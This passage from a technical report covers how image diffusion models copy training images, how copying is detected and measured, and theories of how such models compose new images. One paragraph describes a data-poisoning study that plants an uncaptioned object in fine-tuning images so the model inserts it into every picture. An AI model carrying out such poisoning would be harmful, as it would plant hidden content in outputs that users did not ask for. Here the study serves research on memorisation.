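Both groups connected copying with duplicates. Nasr and colleagues mostly extracted images with at least 100 near-copies in the training data, though they had searched only among heavily duplicated ones. In the study by Somepalli and colleagues, the training images behind matches above 0.5 appeared 34.1 times on average, against 11.6 for a random image. But images can be copied without being duplicated. Nasr and colleagues also tried 500 unusual images on Imagen, a larger Google model, and extracted three that occurred only once in its training data; the same approach failed on 10,000 images with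 Stable Diffusion. Somepalli and colleagues also point out that repeating every image in a dataset 1,000 times should change nothing if the number of training updates stays the same. Copying probably depends on how often the model trains on an image, relative to how much else it has to learn.

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable one that was not close to any training image. A model can evidently learn a face from many photographs without reproducing one of them. It may be able to learn a signature the same way, since a signature is a much simpler shape than a face.

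They also ran into the blue-sky problem with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. One output had a training image at a distance of only 0.06, but many other pictures of sky were about as close. Another was a real copy, although its source was slightly further away, at 0.07, because almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. So they replaced the fixed threshold with a ratio:

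ratio = d(output, closest image) / [0.5 × average d(output, 50 closest images)]

A low ratio means that one training image is much closer than its rivals.

### Templates

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a way to search that needs less computation. Stable Diffusion produces a nearly finished picture after a single denoising step when given a memorised caption, but a blur when given other captions. One step per caption was therefore enough to identify the captions suspected of being memorised.

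Some suspicious captions produced a sharp picture that did not match the training image paired with the caption. Webster searched LAION for the source and found long series of shop photographs, such as one furnished room shown repeatedly with different carpets. The model reproduced the room and varied the carpet, so Webster had to mask the carpet and compare the rest to confirm the match.

Removing duplicates helps less against such templates than against exact copies. Webster's table lists 71 exact copies and 45 templates for Stable Diffusion 1. For Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed near-duplicates before training, it lists 4 exact copies and 21 templates, although Webster's text mentions no exact copies for that version. A filter that compares whole images doesn't flag two rooms with different carpets as duplicates, so the model still trains on the same sofa and window each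 time.

Getty's watermark also stayed the same while the pictures under it varied, but it appeared on thousands of unrelated photographs, whereas a room may come from only one.

### A test with a known error rate

All these studies count scores on one side of a line, without a good estimate of how often a model that copied nothing would cross it. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, supply one. Their test for a whole model needs a set of training images, an equally large set of similar images that the model never saw, and some outputs. A statistic S measures how much closer the outputs are to the training images than to the unseen ones. The researchers then shuffle the labels "training" and "unseen" at random B times, recalculate S each time, and compute

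p = (1 + number of shuffles with S at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

If the model's outputs are unrelated to which images it was trained on, the real labels are equivalent to one more random shuffle. The chance of p ≤ 0.05 is then at most 5%, for any statistic and any number of images. With B = 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.005. The guarantee requires that images be split at random into training and unseen sets. Stable Diffusion has no such split, so using the test there requires assuming that the two sets are comparable.

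With a looser baseline, a test can find copying where there was none. Majhi and Bagchi showed this with a toy model that never sees its supposed training set but produces very typical data. The model scored −9.8 on an older test, where anything below about −2 is normally taken as significant evidence of copying. Their own test gave p = 0.91, which is not significant. Typical outputs are close to all real examples, whether or not the model learned from them. The same could happen with magazine cartoons, which have a lot in common.

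The result also depends on the choice of statistic. When S was the share of outputs whose nearest neighbour was a training image, seven of 24 small generators that copied essentially nothing failed the test. These models did lean slightly towards their training data, without reproducing it. When S counted only near-duplicates, none of the 24 failed, while all four generators that did copy still failed.

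To test a single image, Majhi and Bagchi generate pictures from its caption, take their median SSCD similarity to the suspected source, and rank that median among those for captions whose images the model has not memorised. This test confirmed 36 of 61 suspected images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false positives among those confirmed to 5%. Testing instead whether the outputs are closer to the source than to random images raised 596 false alarms among 2,365 harmless captions, because a picture generated from an image's caption will naturally look more like that image than like a random one.

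When the researchers added four random tokens to each prompt, the audit confirmed only 11 of the 36. This would be expected from retrieval, since the copy depends on wording close to the original caption. The names on ChatGPT's generic cartoons seem to depend less on wording, although nobody has measured this.

### 1,184 matches, 40 with the paired image

Majhi and Bagchi then tested Stable Diffusion 2 with prompts that Webster had extracted. For 197 prompts, they could still download a training image with a matching caption. Merging near-duplicates left 164 candidate images, mostly product photographs from the company Shaw Floors. They generated eight pictures per prompt, 1,576 in total. Only 40 scored above 0.5 against the image paired with their prompt, and the audit confirmed none of the 164 candidates. But 1,184 pictures (75%) scored above 0.5 against at least one candidate.

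Many captions brought back a layout shared by several photographs. If the model had learned each photograph separately, each caption should have brought back its own. The largest group of candidates consists of 65 pictures of one room with different floorings, and the model seems to have learned the room but not which floor belongs to which caption. This template copying still counts as retrieval, because an investigator can trace the room to a small group of pictures.

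The suspect prompts' high scores can't be explained by the number of comparisons, even though comparing each output with 164 images gives it more chances of a high score. Outputs from unrelated captions were compared with the same 164 images, and none of those captions had a typical best score above 0.16, against a median of 0.72 for the suspect prompts. Majhi and Bagchi acknowledge that a better control would have used flooring captions that the model had not memorised, since pictures of floors resemble each other anyway.

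The median similarity to the paired image, 0.03, fits the template account less neatly. It was lower than the 0.058 for ordinary captions and their own images. If every paired image had shown the same room as the output, the median should have been much higher. Many of the paired images may have been close-ups of a carpet, or the wrong images, because matching by caption is less reliable than a reverse image search.

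Anyone who had checked only the paired images would have concluded that Stable Diffusion 2 copied almost nothing.

### Finding the copied region

*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* offers a way to find copied regions without the training images. In Stable Diffusion, *cross-attention* gives each patch of the picture a set of weights over the words of the prompt and a marker for the prompt's end. At the last denoising step, when the picture is almost complete, patches normally put hardly any weight on the end marker, but Chen and colleagues found that copied patches put a lot on it. On a map of these weights, new material is dark and copied material is bright, hence the name "bright ending".

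They used this map as a mask to give the rest of the picture less weight. With 50 denoising steps and a false alarm rate of 1%, an existing detector caught 56% of the pictures with a copied region without the mask and 93% with it. It caught every whole-image copy either way.

The test pictures came from Webster's prompts, and the copied region in them is often most of a room. SSCD did fairly well on these pictures, with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.995 for a measure that used the mask. I expect a signature that covers a hundredth of the picture to be much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues attribute the bright patches to overfitting on repeated captions. A signature that the model learned from hundreds of cartoons with different captions might leave no bright patch, so a corner without one could still contain a close copy of an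 artist's usual signature.

*JaRS* (2026) tests a method for finding memorised regions without a prompt, by measuring the denoiser's sensitivity to changes in its input. On one model, the method perfectly separated copies of whole images from new images. On watermarked samples, its AUC was 0.861, meaning that it ranked a memorised sample above an unmemorised one 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two other methods scored 0.811 and 0.919. Small marks are evidently harder to detect than whole-image copies, even for methods designed to find memorised regions.

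### What a matching signature would look like

To test whether a signature was retrieved, an investigator should cut it out and compare it with other signatures. The ratio that Nasr and colleagues used for blue skies suits this comparison well. The investigator would collect, say, 200 of Loper's published cartoons, keep one copy of each, and measure the distance from the generated "BLOPER" to every genuine signature.

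Suppose genuine signatures are usually about 0.20 apart. If the generated one is 0.04 from the signature on one cartoon and about 0.20 from the others, the model has very probably copied that cartoon's signature. If it is 0.18 from the closest and 0.20 from the rest, the model has learned how Loper signs, much as Stable Diffusion learned Obama's face. To put an error rate on a finding of copying, the investigator can compute the same ratio for each genuine signature against the other 199. If none is as low as the generated one's, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

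A generated signature might also be no closer to Loper's than to those of other cartoonists who sign in capitals. In that case the model may have learned only that cartoons have a short name in the corner. The test has to include other cartoonists' signatures, because almost any signature will look more like Loper's than a random patch of drawing does. The 596 false alarms came from the mistake of using too weak a baseline.

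Researchers can also gather evidence without the training images by generating many signatures and comparing them. If ChatGPT signs 50 new cartoons as Loper and the letters vary about as much as they do in Loper's own handwriting, the model is unlikely to be copying a single stored signature. If the strokes are identical every time, the model might have copied one drawing or learned a standard form of the name, and only a comparison with Loper's genuine signatures could show which.

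### Closed training sets

The companies behind the leading image products of 2026 do not publish their training sets. The methods above mostly depend on access to such data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that earlier extraction studies needed captions, the training images or other outside help. The bright-ending method works without training images but needs the model's internal attention weights, which ChatGPT users cannot see.

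When training data is secret, copying is harder to rule out than to establish. Webster did not know what Midjourney v4 had trained on, but tried about 100 suspicious LAION prompts on it by hand and found 15 copies, eight of them templates. An output that matches a published photograph almost exactly is good evidence that the photograph, or a copy of it, was in the training data, as long as the system did not fetch it from the web. When a search finds no match, the source may be missing from the collection searched, or the method may be too coarse to detect a small mark.

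Even if a complete search found no source, pattern completion and task inference would remain equally possible. The new portrait of Obama had no close match among the training images that Nasr and colleagues checked, but Stable Diffusion could have drawn it without reasoning. An invented cartoonist's name on a retirement card would be a mistake even if the same search found no source for it.

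## Theory: how a model makes new images out of parts of old ones

Stable Diffusion's new portrait of Obama is harder to explain than a copy would be, because a diffusion model that perfectly minimised its training loss on a fixed set of images could produce only those images. Real models don't reach that minimum, which allows them to produce new images. The way they fall short also suggests where stray signatures come from.

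### The ideal denoiser returns only training images

Take N training images, x₁ to x_N. Pick one at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel, which gives a noisy image z. (The earlier formula for xₜ amounts to the same thing once we divide by √ᾱₜ, with s² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ.) If image i was the source, the noise must have been z − xᵢ. The probability density of that noise is proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2s²), where ‖z − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences. Every image had the same chance of being the source, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it was image i is

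aᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2s²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖² / 2s²)

This kind of expression is a *softmax*. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities:

D(z) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N

This is the ideal denoiser. It needs no neural network, only the formula and the training images.

To see what it does, shrink cartoons to two pixels. The first pixel is the scene (0 for a dentist's surgery, 1 for a desert island) and the second is the corner (1 if signed, 0 if blank). The training set contains a signed dentist cartoon, A = (0, 1), and an unsigned island cartoon, B = (1, 0). Suppose that partway through sampling the noisy image is (0.40, 0.70) and s is 1. The squared distance is 0.25 to A and 0.85 to B, so the weight on A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 57%. The sampler now halves the noise by moving halfway towards the estimate,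 and repeats:

| Noise level s | Noisy image | Weight on A | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.70) | 57% | (0.43, 0.57) |
| 0.5 | (0.41, 0.64) | 71% | (0.29, 0.71) |
| 0.25 | (0.35, 0.67) | 99.4% | (0.01, 0.99) |
| 0.125 | (0.18, 0.83) | 100% | (0.00, 1.00) |

The last step, to zero noise, gives (0, 1), which is cartoon A. Starting points nearer to B end at B. Except for points exactly as close to A as to B, every starting point ends at one of the two cartoons, so the sampler never draws the island with a signature or the dentist without one.

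*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop in which a training image gets more weight as the noisy image approaches it, which pulls the noisy image closer still. The same happens with a million cartoons. An ideal denoiser would produce signed cartoons in exactly the proportion found in the training set, like the perfect learner in the base-rate example, but only by reproducing the signed ones. Loper's signature would appear only on Loper's drawings, and the Parton tribute could not exist. Any originality in a diffusion model's images must therefore come from the model's failure to reach the optimum of its training objective.

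### Patch mosaics

Many failures would produce only blur or static. To find which one produces sensible new pictures, Kamb and Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, studied convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input (*locality*) and apply the same weights at every position (*equivariance*). They worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It has the same form as the ideal denoiser, but it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of the same size, at any position in any training image, and averages the central pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches.

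In the two-pixel example, the scene and the corner are independent when the patch is one pixel wide. Each becomes 0 or 1 regardless of the other, so all four combinations can occur, including a signed desert island, even though nobody drew one.

Kamb and Ganguli give the example of a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, with patches of three by three pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images, but the local one can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, since six of the nine pixels in the patch around each pixel share its colour, but stripes one pixel wide don't. More generally, Kamb and Ganguli prove that if sampling settles, every pixel ends up with the value at the centre of the training patch that best fits its surroundings. The number of these possible *patch mosaics*,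 as they call them, grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The patches shrink during sampling. Kamb and Ganguli measured trained networks and found that each pixel depends on a wide area at first, but on a patch less than about five pixels across towards the end. This explains why a network trained on pictures of clothes sometimes draws trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, the network draws each side of the picture without information about how many legs are on the other. The formula makes the same mistake when given the same starting noise. A conference talk on this line of work, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, counts garbled text among these inconsistencies. The smears on the Lensa portraits would fit, since each small patch looks like handwriting but nothing makes the strokes add up to a name. But "BLOPER" in clear capitals needs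 coordination across six letters, which tiny patches can't supply.

The theory also accounts for where signatures appear. Convolutional networks usually pad the border of an image with zeros, so a patch near the edge contains some information about its position. When the theory includes padding, corner patches match only corner patches from the training images. A mosaic of cartoons would therefore tend to have its signature in the corner, even though the formula contains nothing about authorship.

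To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They report median r² values (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best match on each of four sets of small images: digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. In their more detailed comparisons, the values go as low as 0.89. This is high agreement for a formula whose only adjustable quantity is the patch size at each step.

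Agreement is weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. On 100 pictures of everyday objects, the formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted. Local patches evidently explain much of such a picture, but not what makes it a picture of a recognizable object.

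In this theory, retrieval and pattern completion are the same operation on patches of different sizes, so whether a mosaic counts as retrieval depends on how large its patches are. A five-pixel patch of blank paper matches thousands of cartoons, and nobody could trace it to one of them. But if the patches remained large enough to hold a whole signature, and only one drawing had a signature that fitted, the same formula would copy that signature under a new scene. This is called local memorisation.

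### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Transformers, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also produce new images. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that networks learn to favor nearby pixels from their training images. The paper measures how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel, and finds similar patterns in a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same data.

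Both patterns resembled those of the *Wiener filter*, the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums. The filter breaks an image down into components, each a set of pixels that tend to vary together, and keeps the fraction

v / (v + s²)

of each component, where v is its variance across the training images. With s² = 1, a component with variance 4 keeps 80% of its strength and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. In varied photographs the pixels that vary together are mostly neighbours, so the filter is local. In centred portraits, the two eyes vary together, and Lukoianov and colleagues found that networks trained on such portraits link distant parts of the face.

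They then added a W to every image in a training set, always in the same place but in a random colour. In one version, the W was too faint to notice. A network trained from scratch on these images learned to use the whole W-shaped region when it estimated a pixel, even at low noise levels, where it otherwise relies on nearby pixels.

A stock agency does something similar when it stamps its logo on every preview. If the result carries over, a network that trains on thousands of watermarked photographs should learn to treat the watermark's pixels as a unit, however far apart they are, and could complete the logo from a hint of it. However, the experiment measured which pixels the network relied on, not how often such a network draws an unwanted W.

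Lukoianov and colleagues also compared several formulas with trained networks on 128 pictures per dataset. The average r² values were:

| | Everyday objects | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches derived from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network, trained from a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

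The patch theory does far worse here than in Kamb and Ganguli's tests. The two groups compared it with different networks, and it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Even the best formula does much worse than the second network, so trained networks share behavior that none of these theories captures.

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) suggests that timing also matters. They found that local patches predict the outputs of transformers and of convolutional networks with attention quite well early in training, with median r² values of about 0.85 to 0.93. The agreement peaks after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declines. Lukoianov and colleagues' account seems more useful for watermarks, because it explains how a network could link the two ends of a logo that spans the picture.

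### When networks copy and when they generalise

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs each reproduced their training images, and those trained on 1,000 generated distorted versions of their training images. With 100,000 photographs each, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble any photograph in either set.

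Two networks with no training images in common can't agree by copying the same photograph, so they must have learned something about celebrity portraits in general. Their agreement doesn't show that they learned it correctly, since they could share a bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found such a bias when they tested their networks on artificial images. A different method would have worked better on these images, but the networks partly kept one suited to photographs. Two generators could likewise both add signatures to too many cartoons.

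A shared source is still the better explanation for the two AI products that produced the same watermarked diagram, with boxes and arrows in identical places. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' result shows that outputs can match without one, but their networks had the same architecture and starting noise, which two separate products are very unlikely to share.

Whether a model copies also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale images of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000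 steps with 1,000 images and 3 million with 10,000.

Larger training sets delay copying, and not only because the network trains on each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every step, so that networks with small and large sets trained on each image equally often, and the larger sets still delayed copying. They attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions before jagged ones, since the ideal denoiser is very jagged at low noise. In the two-pixel example, when s is 0.125, a small change near the midpoint switches the estimate from one cartoon to the other. With more training images, the network has more such jumps to learn. Bonnaire and colleagues worked with networks of 1 to 16 million parameters, far smaller than commercial generators, so the figure of 300 steps should not be applied elsewhere.

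Hunt and colleagues' local denoiser starts to copy when the noisy patch around a pixel carries enough information to single out one training image. Singling out one of N images takes log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million images.

This gives a rough way to think about signatures. Suppose an identical "BLOPER" appears on 200 of a million training images. A patch that shows it clearly cuts the candidates from a million to 200, which is about 12 bits of information. The patch identifies the artist but not the drawing, so the denoiser will average over 200 scenes. If the name appeared on only one drawing, the same patch would supply all 20 bits needed to identify that drawing, and the denoiser would copy its pixels. Real signatures vary from one drawing to the next, so a patch that showed the variations clearly would carry more information and make copying more likely.

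### Common features come first

These results don't distinguish between training examples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) finds that a network memorises typical examples first. There was reason to expect outliers to come first, because once a network has learned the general pattern, most of its remaining error comes from unusual examples.

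The researchers used artificial data in which they could identify every part. A simple grammar starts with one symbol and replaces it with a pair, choosing among four rules. It then does the same to each new symbol, producing a string of 16 symbols after four rounds. Like pictures, the strings are made of parts that are made of smaller parts. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, and the researchers used 20,000 different ones for training. At one chosen level, they made some rules more common than others. For example, if the probability of the kth rule is proportional to 1/k, the grammar uses the most common rule 48% of the time and the least common 12%.

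Copied fragments are hard to count because an honest sampler will also produce fragments that happen to be in the training set. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat the outputs as a mixture. With probability λ the model copies a fragment from the training set, and otherwise it picks a valid fragment at random. If the training set contains a fraction f of all valid fragments of a given kind, the share of generated fragments that also occur in the training set is

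share = λ + (1 − λ) f, so λ = (share − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose the training set contains 40% of the valid fragments, and 58% of the generated ones are in it. Then λ is 0.18 / 0.60, or 0.3. Only the excess over 40% is evidence of copying, and it isn't conclusive, because anything else that makes the model produce training fragments more often also raises λ.

The same caution applies to cartoonists' names. Even if all of a generator's signatures belong to real artists, we can't tell whether it is copying without knowing how many plausible names the training data left unused. For the iStock watermark, the estimate is undefined. There is only one valid version and the training data contain it, so f is 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Counting correct logos therefore can't distinguish copying the logo from having learned what it looks like.

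The networks first learned to produce valid strings that were not in the training set. With more training, they began to reproduce training strings, starting with those made of common parts, even though each string occurred only once in the training set. Copying of fragments increased before any complete copies appeared. At the start of this stage, the networks also used the most common rule too often and the rarer ones too seldom. The paper calls this overproduction of common features "slop".

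The researchers found the same order in a network trained on 10,000 photographs of faces. The network first copied faces with common combinations of 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, and its new faces became more typical before it began copying. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues extracted three unusual images from Imagen, which is consistent with this finding because a network that memorises common examples first may still memorise rare ones later.

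Magazine cartoons are often signed, so a generator in the slop phase might sign more often than the cartoonists did, and use the most prolific cartoonists' names more often than their share of the training data would predict. It could do this without copying any one drawing. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, and results from 16-symbol strings and small faces may not hold for a system as different as ChatGPT.

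### How guidance exaggerates a mark

Guidance does something similar at the time of drawing, and its effect is easier to calculate. At each step the system runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, then extrapolates from one estimate through the other:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for estimates of the noise. Suppose a mark appears in 60% of the training images that fit a prompt and in 10% of all images. Under heavy noise, the denoiser's estimate for a pixel of that mark is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.1 without it, where 1 is solid ink. With w = 3, the guided estimate is 0.1 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.6, which is darker than solid ink, and the sampler moves towards that value.

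The usual interpretation is the formula given earlier for guidance, known as the *tilted density* and also written p(x | c)ʷ p(x)¹⁻ʷ, where c is the prompt. If images differ only in whether they have the mark, the odds of a mark become

(odds with the prompt)ʷ × (odds overall)¹⁻ʷ

Here the odds are 1.5 with the prompt and 1/9 overall. At w = 3 this gives 1.5³ × 9² = 273 to 1, so the mark appears in about 99.6% of images instead of 60%. Guidance also works in the other direction. If a mark appears in 10% of all images, its share of the generated ones changes like this:

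| Share among images that fit the prompt | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Guidance nearly eliminates a mark that is rarer than average in a genre. A guided generator could therefore put signatures on almost every magazine cartoon and almost no passport photograph. It would then seem to have worked out which pictures need a signature, when guidance had only exaggerated a difference between genres.

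The exact tilt does not necessarily favour famous names. If two artists publish only in the genre that the prompt describes, p(x | c) and p(x) differ by the same factor for both, so their relative shares stay the same.

In practice, guidance only approximates the tilt. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that neither of two standard samplers produces the tilted density. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this is because guidance combines two noisy distributions, which is not the same as combining the clean ones and then adding noise. In a toy example with w = 5, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found that the samples clustered too tightly and some landed where the original data are scarce.

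According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), guidance suppresses the less common kinds of image early in sampling and reduces the variation within each kind later. That might favour prolific artists after all. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising w from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 typically makes the diversity of the images collapse. The 99.6% figure is best taken as showing the direction and rough strength of the effect.

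Developers accept the loss of variety because guided pictures look better. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a diffusion transformer whose FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 9.62 to 2.27 when the guidance weight w rose from 1 to 1.5.

### Novelty, reasoning and large systems

Kamb and Ganguli's formula produces new pictures from two training images without representing what a picture is for. An original scene is therefore not, by itself, evidence of reasoning. Nor is an original scene with a mark that is suitable only in the sense that such marks usually appear in that place.

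The basic paradox applies to a system like ChatGPT even if its image generator is autoregressive, since a model that fitted a finite set of token sequences perfectly would produce only those sequences. It is less clear that the patch results apply. Kamb and Ganguli studied small networks that drew images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, without text, as did Lukoianov and colleagues. The theory also matched the output less closely for networks with attention, which large systems depend on. None of the theories includes a planner, or the later training in which people or programs score the outputs.

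The largest gap in the theory concerns captions. Given a prompt, the ideal denoiser averages only the training images whose captions match it. If only one image matches, the denoiser returns that image at the first step. This agrees with Webster's finding that a memorised caption produces a nearly finished picture after one step. But if no image matches, the average has no terms and is undefined. Most prompts match no training caption, including a request for a cartoon of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry entering heaven together. To draw that cartoon, a network has to apply what it learned from other captions, and a theory of patches does not describe how.

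## Experiments that change the training data or the network

Experiments can help explain cases that patch theory doesn't cover. To find out why a network adds a signature to a cartoon when the prompt doesn't mention one, researchers can change the training data or the network and check whether the pictures change.

Outputs alone leave too many explanations open. Suppose ChatGPT signs more of its cartoons when the prompt names a magazine. The magazine's name may cause the signature, but people who name a magazine may also ask for ink lines, and the ink lines may be the real cause. If a researcher instead adds an object to the training pictures, and the new model draws it where the old one didn't, the change to the pictures must be responsible. A researcher can also test the network by fixing the prompt and the starting noise, switching off one component, and comparing the pictures made with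 and without it. If the signature disappears and the rest of the cartoon is intact, that component helped produce the signature.

If switching off some of a network's components removes the signature, the signature is not necessarily stored in those components. Switching off the whole network would also remove it, so these experiments need controls, such as switching off the same number of components at random.

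### A toy that no caption mentioned

The experiment closest to a stray signature is in *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned SDXL, an open diffusion model, on pictures that all contained the same poo-emoji toy. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of images.) The toy appeared in various places and styles, and no caption described it. When the researchers then gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every generated picture.

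Every fine-tuning picture contained the toy, so a model that matched this set would always draw it, just as the perfect learner in the base-rate example signs 90% of its cartoons. Jang and colleagues call the result memorisation. In this report's terms it looks more like pattern completion, because the model put the toy into new scenes. It is certainly not task inference, because a campfire scene does not require the toy.

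It probably matters that the captions didn't mention the toy. In DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject, the captions give the subject a made-up name, and users include that name in a prompt to generate it. Without a name for the toy, the model could associate it only with the pictures in general. Captions usually don't mention signatures either. If they did, a prompt that left signatures out might produce fewer of them, but the toy experiment didn't test this because it had no comparison group with captions that named the toy.

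The experiment also had an extremely high proportion of training images with the unrequested object. A general training set contains signed cartoons among many unsigned photographs, so a model has to learn which kinds of pictures have signatures. To see how a model links an unrequested object to certain prompts, we need a less uniform training set.

### Light bulbs for ideas

Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Understanding (Un)Intended Memorization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 60,000 prompts and the pictures that Midjourney, a commercial generator, made from them. They gave the model the prompt "When a man came up with a brilliant idea" before and after fine-tuning. The original model mostly produced pictures of bearded men in black and white, often with writing in the picture. The fine-tuned model produced a prominent light bulb. The researchers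 write that the man had disappeared, although their list of features in the new pictures still includes men.

About 5% of the fine-tuning pictures whose prompts contained the word "idea" showed a light bulb. This is a small share for something that came to dominate the output. Guidance might account for the jump. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of all pictures contains a light bulb. The formula for the tilted density then turns odds of 5 to 95 into

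(5/95)³ × (1/999)⁻² ≈ 146 to 1

at w = 3, so more than 99% of the pictures would have one. The real figure depends on how common light bulbs are elsewhere in the data and on the guidance setting. But a mark can evidently be rare among the matching training images and still be common in the output, provided that it is much rarer everywhere else.

Retrieval of a single picture is an unlikely explanation. The model was trained on one image at a time for at most 50,000 steps, fewer than the number of training images, so each image was used less than once on average. Near-duplicates could still have given the model more training on a few scenes.

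This experiment is less controlled than the one with the toy. Fine-tuning on 60,000 Midjourney pictures changes the model's style and much else, as well as its tendency to draw light bulbs. Naseh and colleagues say only that the word "idea" likely triggered the bulb, and they used a few example prompts. A stronger test would remove just the pictures with light bulbs from the training data, much like the data ablation proposed later for signatures.

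A separate problem is that their definitions depend on what users expect and don't show whether a model has copied a particular picture. They count a feature as memorised if it appears in more than a chosen percentage of the model's pictures for a prompt. They call the memorisation intended if users would expect the feature, and unintended if they wouldn't. Mosques in pictures of Istanbul count as intended, and about 23% of the training images with "Istanbul" in the caption had mosque features. The light bulb counts as unintended, although many people would think it a good way to draw an idea. A signature on a magazine cartoon could be either, depending on whom we ask.

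### Borders that a model can only remember

Researchers can test whether a model remembers an image or is completing a pattern by adding something unguessable to the training data. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave each training image a border in a random shade of grey. After training, the model was shown an image without its border, together with the caption, and asked to fill the border in. The shade is unrelated to the picture, so a model that produces the right one more often than chance would predict must have kept information about that particular image.

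When the same image appeared several times in the training set, each copy had its own random shade. With two copies, the model came within 0.005 of one of the shades for 10% of the images. With five copies, it did so for 36%. If the shades are spread evenly from 0 to 1, random guesses would come that close about 2% and 5% of the time, so the model had remembered some of the shades. The looser threshold of 0.1 can't be used to separate memory from luck here, because a random guess would fall within 0.1 of at least one of five shades about two-thirds of the time, and the model did so for 68% of the images.

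Chance matches also complicate their test of how exact the model's memory is. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 images and counted 68 matches within 0.005. If they queried each image once, random guessing would give about 50 matches, so perhaps 18 came from memory. When they slightly cropped, rotated or blurred the images and repeated the queries, the count fell to between 42 and 62. That is close to the number expected by chance, so small changes to the image seem to have eliminated most of the matches that came from memory.

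The same calculation weakens Kriplani and colleagues' conclusion that the picture triggers the memory of the border and the wording matters little. They drew it from tests of four methods of disturbing the prompt, which had reduced copying as measured by SSCD but hardly changed the number of matching borders. The conclusion may be true, but if most of the matches occurred by chance, even a method that erased every memory would have made little difference to the count.

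A handwritten signature falls between these borders and a stock agency's logo, which a model can draw without remembering any one picture. A researcher could cover the corner of a published cartoon and ask a model to complete it. The right name would be weak evidence of retrieval, because the drawing style may identify the artist. Reproducing the slant and spacing found only on that cartoon would be stronger evidence, comparable to reproducing a border in SolidMark's test.

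### A rule, or the nearest example?

People who believe that image models only imitate can cite an experiment with bouncing balls. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models on simulations whose physical rules they knew exactly. In the simplest simulation, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model saw three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers then measured the ball's speed in each generated frame and averaged how far it was from the correct speed.

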